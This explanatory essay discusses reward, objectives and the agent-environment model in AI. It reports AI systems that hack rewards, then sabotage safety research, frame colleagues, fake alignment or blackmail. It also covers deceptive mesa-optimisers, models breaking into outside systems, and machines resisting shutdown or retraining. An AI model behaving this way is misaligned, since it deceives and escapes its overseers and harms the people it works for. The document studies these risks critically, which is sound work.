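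Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner answers this objection by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent is rewarded only at a certain goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that head for red objects. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet most people don't spend their lives trying to do that. Some algorithms have been proven to converge on the policy with the highest reward, but Turner points out that the proofs require the agent to try every action, which would soon destroy a real robot.

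Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was sceptical in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, a policy of doing whatever brings reward should outscore a policy of doing the task, so training should come to favour it. Steve Byrnes replied that a system that already cares about the task might avoid the experiences that would teach it to care about reward. The disagreement depends partly on how closely reward matches success at the task. If the two always match, training can't distinguish between the policies. But Lukas Finnveden noted that if people supply the reward, a system can nearly always score slightly higher by working out what they will rate highly. In 2023 Turner added that the essay addresses methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards, without a learned model of the environment.

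If Turner is right, this kind of training is unlikely to produce Cohen and colleagues' agent, which holds a card in front of its own camera. Leaving the reward exposed still wouldn't be safe. Quintin Pope, another researcher, remarked that a machine might seize the reward button to stop people from using it to change the machine's values.

Turner advises researchers to stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximise and to ask what a system learns from each reward. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) summarises a later essay in which he criticises the whole plan of capturing what people want in an objective and then getting an AI system to care only about that. On his account, a badly written reward still does damage, because it strengthens the wrong routines.

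### Learned optimisers and red mugs

*Risks from Learned Optimization* had already separated the two objectives in 2019. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with training that produces an optimizer in their strong sense, with an internal objective of its own. They called the training objective the *base objective* and the system's own the *mesa-objective*. The two can lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour later. In the case that worried them most, the system understands that it is in training and behaves well so that training won't alter its objective. Chris van Merwijk, a co-author, commented that the paper already contained Turner's main point. Turner replied that the paper keeps calling reward an objective, which hides the point.

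A system can also end up with the wrong goal without any deception or internal search. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. Suppose the can robot trains in an office where every can is red and nothing else is. "Collect cans" and "collect red things" earn the same reward, so training there cannot favour one over the other. Then the robot moves to an office with silver cans and red mugs. If it learned to collect red things, it will skilfully gather the mugs and leave the cans.

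The reward function was correct and would have given 0 for a mug, so this problem differs from reward hacking, and a better objective wouldn't fix it. Training with silver cans and red mugs would fix it, but only if somebody thinks of the mugs in advance.

### Reward hacking that spread

The training objective can also affect behaviour unrelated to the task. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in other settings. The researchers first told the models about certain loopholes, either in their instructions or through training on made-up documents. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for passing tests on coding tasks that contained those loopholes. Once the models had learned to exploit the loopholes, they also sabotaged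 safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and pretended to be aligned.

Outsiders couldn't check this directly because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They measured misbehaviour with six tests. In one, the framing test, a model working as a trading assistant learns that its program will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can then fabricate the evidence. The table shows the most affected run for each way of telling a model about the loopholes.

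| How the model learned of the loopholes | Most affected model | Average misbehaviour over six tests | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B | 12.8% | 65% |
| Both | Olmo 7B | 14.8% | 71% |

The models learned to cheat fairly reliably, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. Most of the high averages came from the framing test alone. The two GPT-OSS models never learned to cheat from the documents, and the larger one misbehaved less after training when it had both documents and instructions. Olmo 7B also misbehaved slightly more when Golechha and colleagues removed the loopholes, so some of its increase in misbehaviour may have had another cause.

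Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in another open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that cheating earned reward. Misbehaviour rose as the cheating began, but not in runs that never learned to cheat. The most informative comparison is with models trained using *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". These models cheated too, but in the other evaluations they behaved much like models that had never cheated. They had the same tasks and the same reward for cheating as the models trained without the prompt, so the objective alone can't explain what the models learned. The remedy isn't fully reliable, since Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from it in their models.

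Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model before reinforcement learning that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour, using about 56,000 synthetic documents. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debate. But once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than without the documents, with runs scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on their combined measure, against 0.25 to 0.36. The documents had raised misbehaviour somewhat before any reinforcement learning, mostly on a test that tempts the model to use blackmail, though the difference remained when they left that test out. The model's statements about reward hacking were therefore a poor predictor of how later training would change it.

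The effect seems real, but its size varies widely between models. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found a simpler kind of spread, in which models that learn to cheat in one domain also cheat in domains they haven't seen. Developers therefore need to test what a model has learned as well as check its objective, but such tests can miss a lot. After its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had seen no warning of misalignment that severe in its pre-release audits.

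### When the system changes the person

So far the people in the model have stayed the same while the machine learned. An assistance game also gives the person a single objective, θ, that never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let θ change and let the machine influence it. Their co-authors include Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, who helped to develop assistance games. They extend the MDP so that the probabilities of the next state and of the person's next θ both depend on the current state, the current θ and the machine's action:

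T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good for the person as they are now and bad for the person they will become.

In their example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone, which has a reward of 0. Bob hates the first showing, so the reward is −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later showing at +100. The table compares three possible objectives over three steps.

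| Whose judgement counts at each step | Always show them | Never show them | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | Show |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 | Don't show |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 | Show |

Each objective seems less reasonable once we see what it recommends. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to the first row, because they count each click when it happens. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished answers comes closer to the last row, which may help explain why such models flatter their users.

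Most people would side with the original Bob. But if the system instead offers piano lessons, which Bob hates at first and later loves, the first row looks right, even though the numbers are exactly the same. Adding θ to the state, the usual repair for a missing fact, lets the machine predict how Bob will change, but it doesn't determine whether the machine should serve the original Bob or the later one.

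Always serving a person's original preferences can also go wrong. Carroll and colleagues adapt a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose great ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. A machine that serves his original preferences will make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes. Designing a system to plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. It makes slow manipulation less worthwhile, but a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because it ignores the trust it will lose later.

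They compare eight objectives, and each either rewards some unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be much use. The safest allows a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as doing nothing, which protects Bob from the conspiracy theories but also rules out the piano lessons.

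## What does the model leave out about bodies and surroundings?

The can-collecting robot's MDP includes its battery level but not its arm, its wheels or the corridors it drives along. Critics from robotics, biology and philosophy object to this omission because they think the body and its surroundings produce much of the behavior that the agent-environment model attributes to the policy. Some add that a real agent produces its own boundary and standard of success, which the model takes as given.

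### Robots without a central plan

In the early 1980s, a typical research robot sensed its surroundings, built a map, planned a route and only then moved. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks describes robots he built differently, from separate "activity producers" that run in parallel. Each connects directly to the world through sensing and acting, and they exchange few signals with one another. Brooks stacked them in layers. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and a higher one sends it toward distant places. A higher layer can override a lower one, but if the higher layer fails, the lower ones keep working.

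Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected drink cans in an office, as the robot in Sutton and Barto's example does. The part that found a can drove Herbert up to it and stopped, without sending a message to the arm. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and reached out when they stopped turning, and the fingers closed whenever something came between them. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would carry it off as if it had found the can itself.

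Critics accused Brooks of rejecting all internal models. A later review, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his reply that a robot may have partial models of the world. He did, however, reject explicit representations of goals inside the machine.

Agre and Chapman (1987) reached a similar position in *Pengi*, using a program that plays a video game. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks, kicks blocks at bees and dies if a bee gets too close. Pengi seems to plan but has no explicit model of the game. It picks things out by their role, such as "the bee chasing me" or "the block I could kick at it", instead of numbering every bee and block. One rule about kicking therefore covers every bee and block.

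Matthew Ginsberg objected to programs that store a response for every possible situation, and he extended the criticism to Pengi. Such a program can become impossibly large, since 30 yes-or-no facts about a maze give about a billion situations. Chapman defended Pengi in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. Pengi picks things out by role, which helps a good deal in limiting its size, because the number of roles doesn't grow with the number of bees in the game.

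Herbert and Pengi both fit the agent-environment model, since each has a policy. Brooks, Agre and Chapman were attacking the use of detailed maps and plans, which the model never required. But the model doesn't explain why such simple policies are enough. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill look for the explanation in the conventions and arrangements that agents maintain around themselves. For example, a cook who always hangs the knife on the same hook doesn't have to remember where it is. An MDP could include the knife's place on the hook as a fact about the kitchen, but it wouldn't show that the cook's habit keeps that fact true.

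Brooks also wanted AI research to be based on mobile robots. *Intelligence without Robots* replied that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that experiments in them cost less. That reply is more convincing now that AI systems routinely run commands and read the results.

### Two coupled systems

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist, replaced the exchange of observations and actions with a pair of equations. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, treats the agent and the environment as two dynamical systems, meaning systems with rules for how their states change over time. In simplified form, the equations are:

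dx_A/dt = A(x_A, S(x_E))

dx_E/dt = E(x_E, M(x_A))

Here x_A is the agent's state and x_E is the environment's. S gives the environment's effect on the agent through its senses, and M gives the agent's effect on the environment through its motors. A and E give how fast each state changes. The equations contain no reward and no separate step for selecting an action. Beer instead describes a well-adapted agent as one whose joint behaviour with its environment satisfies some constraint, such as keeping the agent alive.

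Suppose a robot drives along a painted line. Let y be its distance to the right of the line and x the sideways speed its controller commands, with dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x. If someone clamps the robot one unit to the right, x falls without limit. If the controller jams at x = 1, the robot drifts to the right without limit. When the controller and the robot's motion affect each other, the robot weaves from side to side across the line. Neither produces the weaving alone, so it can't be assigned to one or the other.

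Beer worked through a fuller example in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*. A simulated agent slides left and right beneath falling objects and has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It has seven distance sensors and 14 simulated neurons. The model has 16 variables, one for each neuron and two for the object's horizontal and vertical position.

Beer's agent identifies a falling object while moving. It centres itself under the object and then sweeps from side to side. Under a circle, the sweeps shrink until the agent is in the right place, and under a diamond, it ends with a large movement away. The sweeps happen because the neurons respond slightly late, which makes the agent overshoot the middle. If the neurons respond faster, the agent becomes much worse at telling the shapes apart. Beer also swapped one shape for the other in mid-fall, and found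 that the agent had no stable decision until it had almost finished acting on it. This is a problem for any plan to keep a machine safe by reading its decision and stopping it before it acts.

This analysis led to the correct prediction that the agent would wrongly catch diamonds in two further ranges of width, both wider than any it had met. But the agent still depended on an objective function, because an evolutionary algorithm chose the connections between its neurons by maximising its average score over 24 trials. The coupled equations explain how the finished agent works, but explaining why it has those connections requires the objective. The best agent scored 99.83% on those trials and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones. It did badly with circles that started in two ranges of positions between the 24 it had trained on.

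The equations also keep a boundary between agent and environment, because S and M are channels, like observations and actions. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) gives a probabilistic version in which the agent and environment affect each other only through such channels, which then form a Markov blanket.

### Who sets the standard of success?

Enactivism is the view that a living thing makes sense of the world by acting in it rather than by building an internal picture of it. Its basic example is the cell. A cell's chemistry produces a membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemistry from washing away, so the cell sets its own boundary. The cell also has a standard of success, because it dies if this process stops. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde built a definition of agency on this idea. Their definition is close to the four conditions that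 Abel and colleagues later used, but it stresses that an agent must define its own individuality and regulate its activity by norms.

The can robot fails this test because its designer chose its boundary and its reward. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object to the whole model on these grounds, since it starts with an agent, an environment and a goal already in place and omits the process that forms them.

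Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, are more sympathetic to reinforcement learning, which is unsurprising because Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis. They ask whether a system evaluates its own behaviour and where its criteria come from. A program trained on labelled pictures relies on the labels to determine whether its answers are right. A thermostat measures how far the temperature is from its target. A reinforcement learning agent does more, because it evaluates its behaviour by the consequences over time. But people supply the criteria in all three cases.

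Hamidi and Deacon, in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, call such norms borrowed. Adding a reward for curiosity doesn't help, because a designer writes that too. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin set out in 2014, is a more serious answer. It calculates reward from bodily needs. In a simple version, each need i has a current level hᵢ and a set point hᵢ*, and the *drive* D is the distance between the two:

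D = √[(h₁* − h₁)² + (h₂* − h₂)² + …]

reward = D before the action − D after it

Suppose a rat is 3 units short of water and 4 units short of food, so D is 5. If it drinks 3 units, D falls to 4 and the reward is 1. If it then drinks another 3, it has too much water, D rises back to 5 and the reward is −1. The reward for the same drink depends on the state of the body, although the reward rule never changes.

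Hamidi and Deacon reply that something still has to fix the set points. In animals, evolution fixed them, but evolution needs organisms that already maintain and copy themselves. They propose starting from thermodynamics instead, with a hypothetical structure like a simple virus. One chemical process makes catalysts, and another assembles a container around them. Either process would run down alone, but together they keep each other going and rebuild the container when it breaks. The structure can succeed or fail at persisting, a standard that nobody gave it. Hamidi and Deacon say that such a process is necessary for agency but not enough to explain human agency, and that they haven't shown how one could arise in a brain.

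The origin of a norm may not matter to behaviour. A robot that recharges because of a reward and one that recharges to maintain itself might act alike for years, though the difference would show when somebody wanted to change the norm.

### Otto's notebook

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers asked where the mind stops. In their example, two people are going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind.

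Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied that being coupled to something doesn't make it part of you, and they called the assumption that it does the *coupling-constitution fallacy*. People need oxygen to think, for example, but few would conclude that air is part of the mind. Adams added that a notebook holds only inert symbols, which lack whatever makes a process mental.

*The Dynamically Extended Mind* (2013) rejects the charge of fallacy. It shows that an artificial nervous system can become a different kind of dynamical system when connected to a body and an environment. It argues that this happens when the coupling is nonlinear, meaning roughly that effects are not proportional to causes, and that the parts then form a single system. The robot on the painted line suggests that this doesn't settle the matter, because a behaviour may need both parts even if only one of them thinks. The robot's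 coupling to the floor is linear, and neither would produce the weaving alone, yet nobody would call the floor part of the robot's mind.

An engineer has less reason to care where the boundary between agent and environment lies, because moving it doesn't change what a system does. The coding assistant that deleted customer records relied on outdated information, as Otto would if his notebook contained an old address. Anyone who can edit the notebook can change what Otto does, whether or not the notebook is part of his mind.

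Tetris players also use their surroundings to think. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio reported in 1994 that even experts keep turning the falling pieces on the screen when they could work out the fit in their heads. Clark and Chalmers attribute this to speed, since a quarter turn on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining it takes about a second. Kirsh and Maglio call such moves *epistemic* actions, because they make the problem easier to think about, and contrast them with *pragmatic* actions, which bring the player closer to the goal.

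### Coherence as a second principle

Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, think that actions like these show reward maximisation is not enough, although Precup also co-authored *Reward is enough*. They agree that arranging one's surroundings may, and should, eventually lead to more reward, but they deny that the pursuit of reward explains why an agent does it. Their argument applies when the agent's observations are not Markov, and it rests partly on how hard such behaviour is to learn.

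Suppose the can-collecting robot is able to label the door of each room it has emptied. Labelling takes time in which it could have collected 0.1 of a can, but later saves it from searching the empty room again. In the corridor, its camera shows the same view whether or not it has just labelled the door behind it. Q-learning values an action by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next observation. If being in the corridor is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, walking on is worth 9 and labelling is worth 8.9. The saved searches raise the value of the corridor, but this raises both totals equally, so Q-learning always values labelling less.

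This is a weakness of a common algorithm, but it doesn't show that reward is the wrong objective. If the state includes which doors have labels, Bellman's equation gives labelling its full value. A learner that waits to see its actual return would also eventually discover the benefit. Harutyunyan and colleagues object that treating the labels as a hidden part of the state assumes that a perfect description of the world already exists for the agent to find. They think the agent partly creates its state by arranging its surroundings.

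Another reply is to subtract a penalty for thinking from the reward and maximise the result, so that choosing how to think becomes a decision problem of its own. An extra rotation of a Tetris piece is then worthwhile because it saves 0.7 seconds. Harutyunyan and colleagues answer that this replaces one hard optimisation with another and risks an infinite regress, since deciding how to think also takes thought. The regress seems less serious if a designer, or evolution, solves the problem in advance.

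The principle they add is *coherence*, a drive towards a good fit between the agent and its environment. To express it, they use complex numbers, which have an angle as well as a size. Let φ be a feature of the environment as the agent perceives it, w the weight the agent gives that feature, and Δ the difference between their angles. Multiplying φ by the complex conjugate of w, written w*, gives

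w*φ = |w||φ| (cos Δ + i sin Δ)

The real part of the product of a feature and a weight is the value, and the imaginary part measures how confused the agent is. If their sizes are 2 and 3 and their angles match, the product is 6. If the angles differ by 60 degrees, it is about 3 + 5.2i. Aligning the angles therefore lets the agent raise the value from 3 to 6 while its reward stays the same. Otto's notebook would be a feature and Inga's memory a weight, and both would count equally in the product.

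The proposal by Harutyunyan and colleagues is still mostly a sketch, with no algorithm or experiment, and they leave the full theory for later. They acknowledge that it disturbs the usual Bellman equation and that complex numbers have no natural order, so "the largest value" needs a new meaning. They also give no procedure for calculating the angle of an actual notebook. And since the agent still tries to increase the real part, coherence may be one more quantity to maximise. They would reply that this value comes from how agent and environment fit together, not from reward, but nobody has yet built an agent that would show what difference that makes.

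### What the model can absorb

A defender of the agent-environment model can answer much of the objection about bodies by treating the body as part of the environment, as Sutton and Barto do. A springy leg then affects the probabilities of the next state, and the best policy makes use of it. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* instead divides the agent into a body and a controller. The body turns light or sound into percepts for the controller and turns the controller's commands into movements. A controller can also have layers, each of which treats those below it as its body, so this design can describe something like Brooks's robots.

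Research on embodiment also often merges the body with its surroundings, which causes a problem when the agent moves to a new environment. A common formulation uses a set X of all the configurations of a body in its environment, a set U of motor commands and a function f: X × U → X that gives the commands' effects. *$G$-systems and 4E Cognitive Science* (2025) points out that the agent's sensor readings in the old environment don't determine what its readings will be in the new one. A company that moves a warehouse robot to a hospital faces this problem when it asks which of its safety tests still apply.

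Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) reply to the claim that robots can manage without models. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, they prove that if an agent can keep things within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute with the heating on and cools at the same rate with it off. A thermostat switches the heating on at 20 degrees or below and off at 21 or above, which keeps the room between 19 and 22. An observer can treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 21 or 22. Each new reading then changes the setting in the way it should change the belief.

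The theorem also applies to a doorstop, but a doorstop's "belief" never changes, so its model is trivial. An enactivist would object that the observer still chooses the boundary and the goal.

### Would a machine with its own norms be safer?

AI's lack of self-produced norms is useful for safety, though enactivists tend to see it as a gap to fill. A designer who forgets to penalise a robot for needing rescue can add the penalty later, but a machine whose norms arose from maintaining itself might have no such setting to change.

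A machine built on the enactive idea might also resist being switched off. Virgo and colleagues suggest that one could formalise the idea by counting a state as acceptable whenever the system still exists. A machine that succeeded by this standard would never let anyone dismantle it. Survival would be its goal from the start, whereas Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser only ended up with survival as its sole remaining goal.

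The danger of a self-maintaining machine depends on what it maintains. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent would mean maintaining its battery, hardware or learned competence. A robot that only keeps its battery near 80% loses nothing if someone switches it off at that level and the charge holds. A robot that protects its hardware has a reason to avoid technicians, and one that protects what it has learned has a reason to avoid retraining, which is one of the main ways developers correct AI systems.

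Bodily needs can be satisfied, so a rat with enough water gains nothing by drinking more, while the pebble collector in *Reward is enough* always gains from another pebble. A machine with a few modest needs might therefore do less damage than one that maximises a total without limit. But it could still have reason to build large stores and strong defences to secure those needs for years ahead. Norms based on a machine's own survival also need not give any weight to people.

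The claims about surroundings have more immediate uses. If an AI system keeps its plans in files, people can read and correct them, although an intruder might also read and alter them. A system that rearranges its surroundings to make its task easier will also make changes that nobody asked for, such as putting labels on doors or leaving extra files on a server. If its objective counts only cans, it has no reason to remove the labels afterwards.

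## What does the model leave out about other agents and institutions?

The agent-environment model has only one agent, so everyone else is part of the environment, whose probabilities are usually fixed. For example, when the can-collecting robot waits in the corridor, people bring it one can per step on average, and its MDP represents them only by that number. If they tire of supplying a robot that never looks for cans, the number changes and the robot's policy may no longer be the best one.

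### Opponents who adapt

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't, and the second player gets the opposite. Suppose the second player has chosen heads 70% of the time. If the first player treats this frequency as a fixed part of the environment, the best policy is to play heads every time, for an expected payoff of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 a round. Once the second player notices and switches to tails, the first player loses 1 every round.

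The first player can avoid this by choosing at random with equal odds, which averages 0 whatever the opponent does. A finite MDP never requires random choice, because it always has an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state.

The history-based definition works better because it lets an environment's response depend on everything that has happened so far. If the second player always plays the opposite of the first player's last choice, the first player can win every round by alternating between heads and tails. But a real opponent who kept losing would change that fixed rule. An opponent who had read the first player's program would not fit the definition, because their choices would depend on the policy itself as well as on past moves.

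A *Markov game* gives the other players policies and rewards of their own. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953 under the name "stochastic game". It consists of:

- a set of n players and a set of states
- a set of actions for each player
- T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), the probability of each next state given everyone's actions
- Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), a separate reward for each player i
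- a discount rate γ

A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process (MDP). A game with more players is also an MDP for one player if all the others keep their policies fixed, so treating people as part of the environment is accurate as long as they don't change their policies in response to what the agent does.

The usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds. A designer can therefore ask how other people will respond to a new policy, a question that an MDP leaves out. The answer is less definite, though, because a game can have several equilibria. Two robots that meet in a corridor can both keep left or both keep right, and the game doesn't determine which they should choose.

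A Markov game still takes the players, their payoffs and the rules as given. Suppose a company models its pavement delivery robots as a game between robots and pedestrians, in which everyone wants to arrive quickly. The model leaves out the shopkeeper whose doorway the robots block, and gives everyone the same payoffs, including a wheelchair user who can't get past a robot. If the council bans the robots, it makes a move that the game doesn't contain. The company could add the council as a player, but only if someone thinks to include it.

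### Users as the environment

A recommender system, such as the program behind a social media feed, treats its users as part of its environment. Its actions are the items it shows, and its reward is often a click or the time people spend watching. It can raise that reward both by finding out what users like and by changing what they like. Russell claims that these systems learn to manipulate people so that their clicks become more predictable, and that this may be contributing to polarisation and extremism.

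Suppose a reader clicks on 60% of football stories and 40% of political ones, but seeing thirty political stories in a row would raise that 40% to 90%. A recommender system that showed those thirty stories instead of football would get an average of 0.2 fewer clicks per story, or 6 fewer in total. It would then get 0.3 more clicks on every later story, so it would recover the loss after 20 more. A system that maximises clicks over more than 50 stories therefore has an incentive to change the reader's preferences, while one that maximises only the next click does not.

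Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) tested this incentive on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove the users' preferences towards a single point, and one that optimised only for immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree. When the researchers penalised a recommender for moving preferences away from where they would have drifted under random recommendations, it avoided most of this influence and still kept the users engaged. But the simulated users' preferences changed according to a theory the researchers had chosen. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody had measured how much harmful influence occurs in practice, and that recommenders had traditionally not optimised for the long term.

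The claim about predictability has even less direct evidence. *Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service* (2018) simulated readers and measured the entropy of their interests, which is lower when a reader sticks to fewer topics. Entropy fell from 3.63 to 1.50 when the service recommended nothing, to 1.21 when it recommended articles by their content, and to 2.80 when it recommended articles based on what other readers liked. Compared with readers who got no recommendations, readers therefore ended up slightly more predictable with content-based recommendations and much less predictable with those based on other readers.

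An experiment on real users shows that a feed can change their political opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The study had nearly 5,000 participants, according to Bocconi University, where one of the authors works. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative. For example, people became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, which may explain why an earlier experiment that turned off Facebook's algorithm found no change in political attitudes. Neither switch significantly affected hostility between supporters of different parties. The experiment doesn't show that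 X's users became more predictable, or that the feed gained engagement by changing their opinions.

A recommender can also raise its reward without changing what people want. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which describes an experiment at Netflix, presents a model in which better recommendations move viewing towards less popular titles. Some people who would have turned down a hit and watched nothing now see something they already wanted.

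Users can also resist recommendations. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore a recommendation to stop their tastes from drifting, and finds that they can prevent the system from persuading them. A Markov game would represent these users better than an MDP with fixed probabilities. Russell is right that recommenders have an incentive to make people more predictable, but there is little evidence so far that real feeds do this.

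### Five traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, object to how computer scientists decide what to include in a model. They criticize research on fair machine learning, which usually considers a program's inputs and outputs but leaves out the institution that uses it. They argue that fairness is a property of a court or an employer, so it makes no sense to call software fair on its own.

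Their main example is a risk score that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Suppose the score recommends releasing 60% of defendants in each of two ethnic groups. The judge follows every recommendation for the first group but detains a quarter of those recommended for release in the second, so the court releases 60% of the first group and 45% of the second. The court treats the groups unequally even though the score still meets the developer's guarantee of equal treatment.

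Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap and describe four others.

| Trap | The designer's mistake | Example with the risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that produces the result | The judge overrides the score |
| Portability | Reusing a tool in a different social setting | Another court has different concerns about fairness |
| Formalism | Reducing a contested idea to a formula | Two definitions of a fair score conflict |
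| Ripple effect | Ignoring how a tool changes the people around it | Judges give more weight to danger, which the score measures, than to rehabilitation |
| Solutionism | Never asking whether to build the tool | People miss hearings because they are poor, which a score can't fix |

The formalism trap caused a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score. Journalists at ProPublica criticised the score because its error rates differed between groups, while its maker called it fair because it was equally accurate for each group. Mathematics can't determine which standard a court should use, even though it can show that two such standards conflict.

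An objective that makes sense in one courthouse may not make sense in another. This is an example of the portability trap, which is a problem for the agent-environment model, whose usefulness depends partly on applying the same methods to different problems.

Selbst and colleagues accept that a model must leave some things out to be useful. They recommend including at least one technical part and one social part, such as the score and the judge, and stating where the model's boundary is whenever a developer offers a guarantee.

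### Who chooses the objective?

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that choosing the boundary and the objective is a political act. Both choices distribute benefits and harms among people with different interests and unequal power.

Suppose a city plans its bus routes with a program that minimises total travel time. A new route would save 90 commuters 2 minutes each and lengthen the journeys of 10 people on an outlying estate by 15 minutes each. The program adopts it because it saves 180 minutes in total and adds 150. A program that minimised the longest journey might reject the same route. The result also depends on whose journeys the program counts. If it counts only current passengers, people on the estate who stop taking the bus drop out of its data, and next year's average journey looks shorter.

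In an assistance game, the machine would treat the right objective for the buses as an unknown fact and look for evidence about it. Dobbe and colleagues call this *normative uncertainty* and contrast it with *normative indeterminacy*, in which people have not agreed on a standard, so there is no fact yet for the machine to learn. As with the flatmates and their heating, more data about the passengers wouldn't show how the city should weigh one group against the other.

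Dobbe and colleagues want developers to give affected people a way to object at every stage. They emphasize *dissent*, meaning feedback that challenges the specification itself. A passenger who reports a late bus helps the program pursue its current objective, while one who says that travel time is the wrong objective is dissenting. They also ask whether people can leave a system ("exit") or change it from within ("voice"). Residents with cars can stop taking the bus, but residents without cars need a say in the route.

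This argument is strongest for public services and systems that could endanger people, which are the cases Dobbe and colleagues concentrate on. It is weaker for chess, where the reward for winning harms nobody. Dobbe and colleagues would also keep open the option of not building a system if people can't agree, but that isn't neutral either. If the city leaves the route alone, the people on the estate keep their shorter journey and the commuters keep their longer one.

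### Objectives as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an objective function with a contract between an employer and a worker. Economists have long held that contracts can't cover every case, because the parties can't foresee everything, writing more terms takes time, and a court can't enforce a term about something it can't observe. A designer who writes a reward faces similar limits. The parties also leave some gaps deliberately because they expect to renegotiate later or let a court decide when more is known, much as a designer expects to revise a reward after testing.

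"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" uses the example of a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room to show the difference institutions make. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human mover whose contract pays only for boxes walks around the vase, knowing that breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Law and custom add a term to the contract that nobody wrote down, and both sides could rely on it when they signed.

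Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a machine needs some way to consult such norms. They don't think a designer could simply program the norms in, because the right action depends too much on the situation. If the boxes contain urgent medical equipment, the mover should probably break the vase to save time, but perhaps not if the patients consider the vase sacred.

The comparison also suggests that designers should sometimes make a reward weaker than they could. Economists have shown that paying people for what is easy to measure can draw effort away from what isn't. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving. A strong reward for speed could make a self-driving car worse at letting other drivers in if its designers have no reliable way to reward courtesy.

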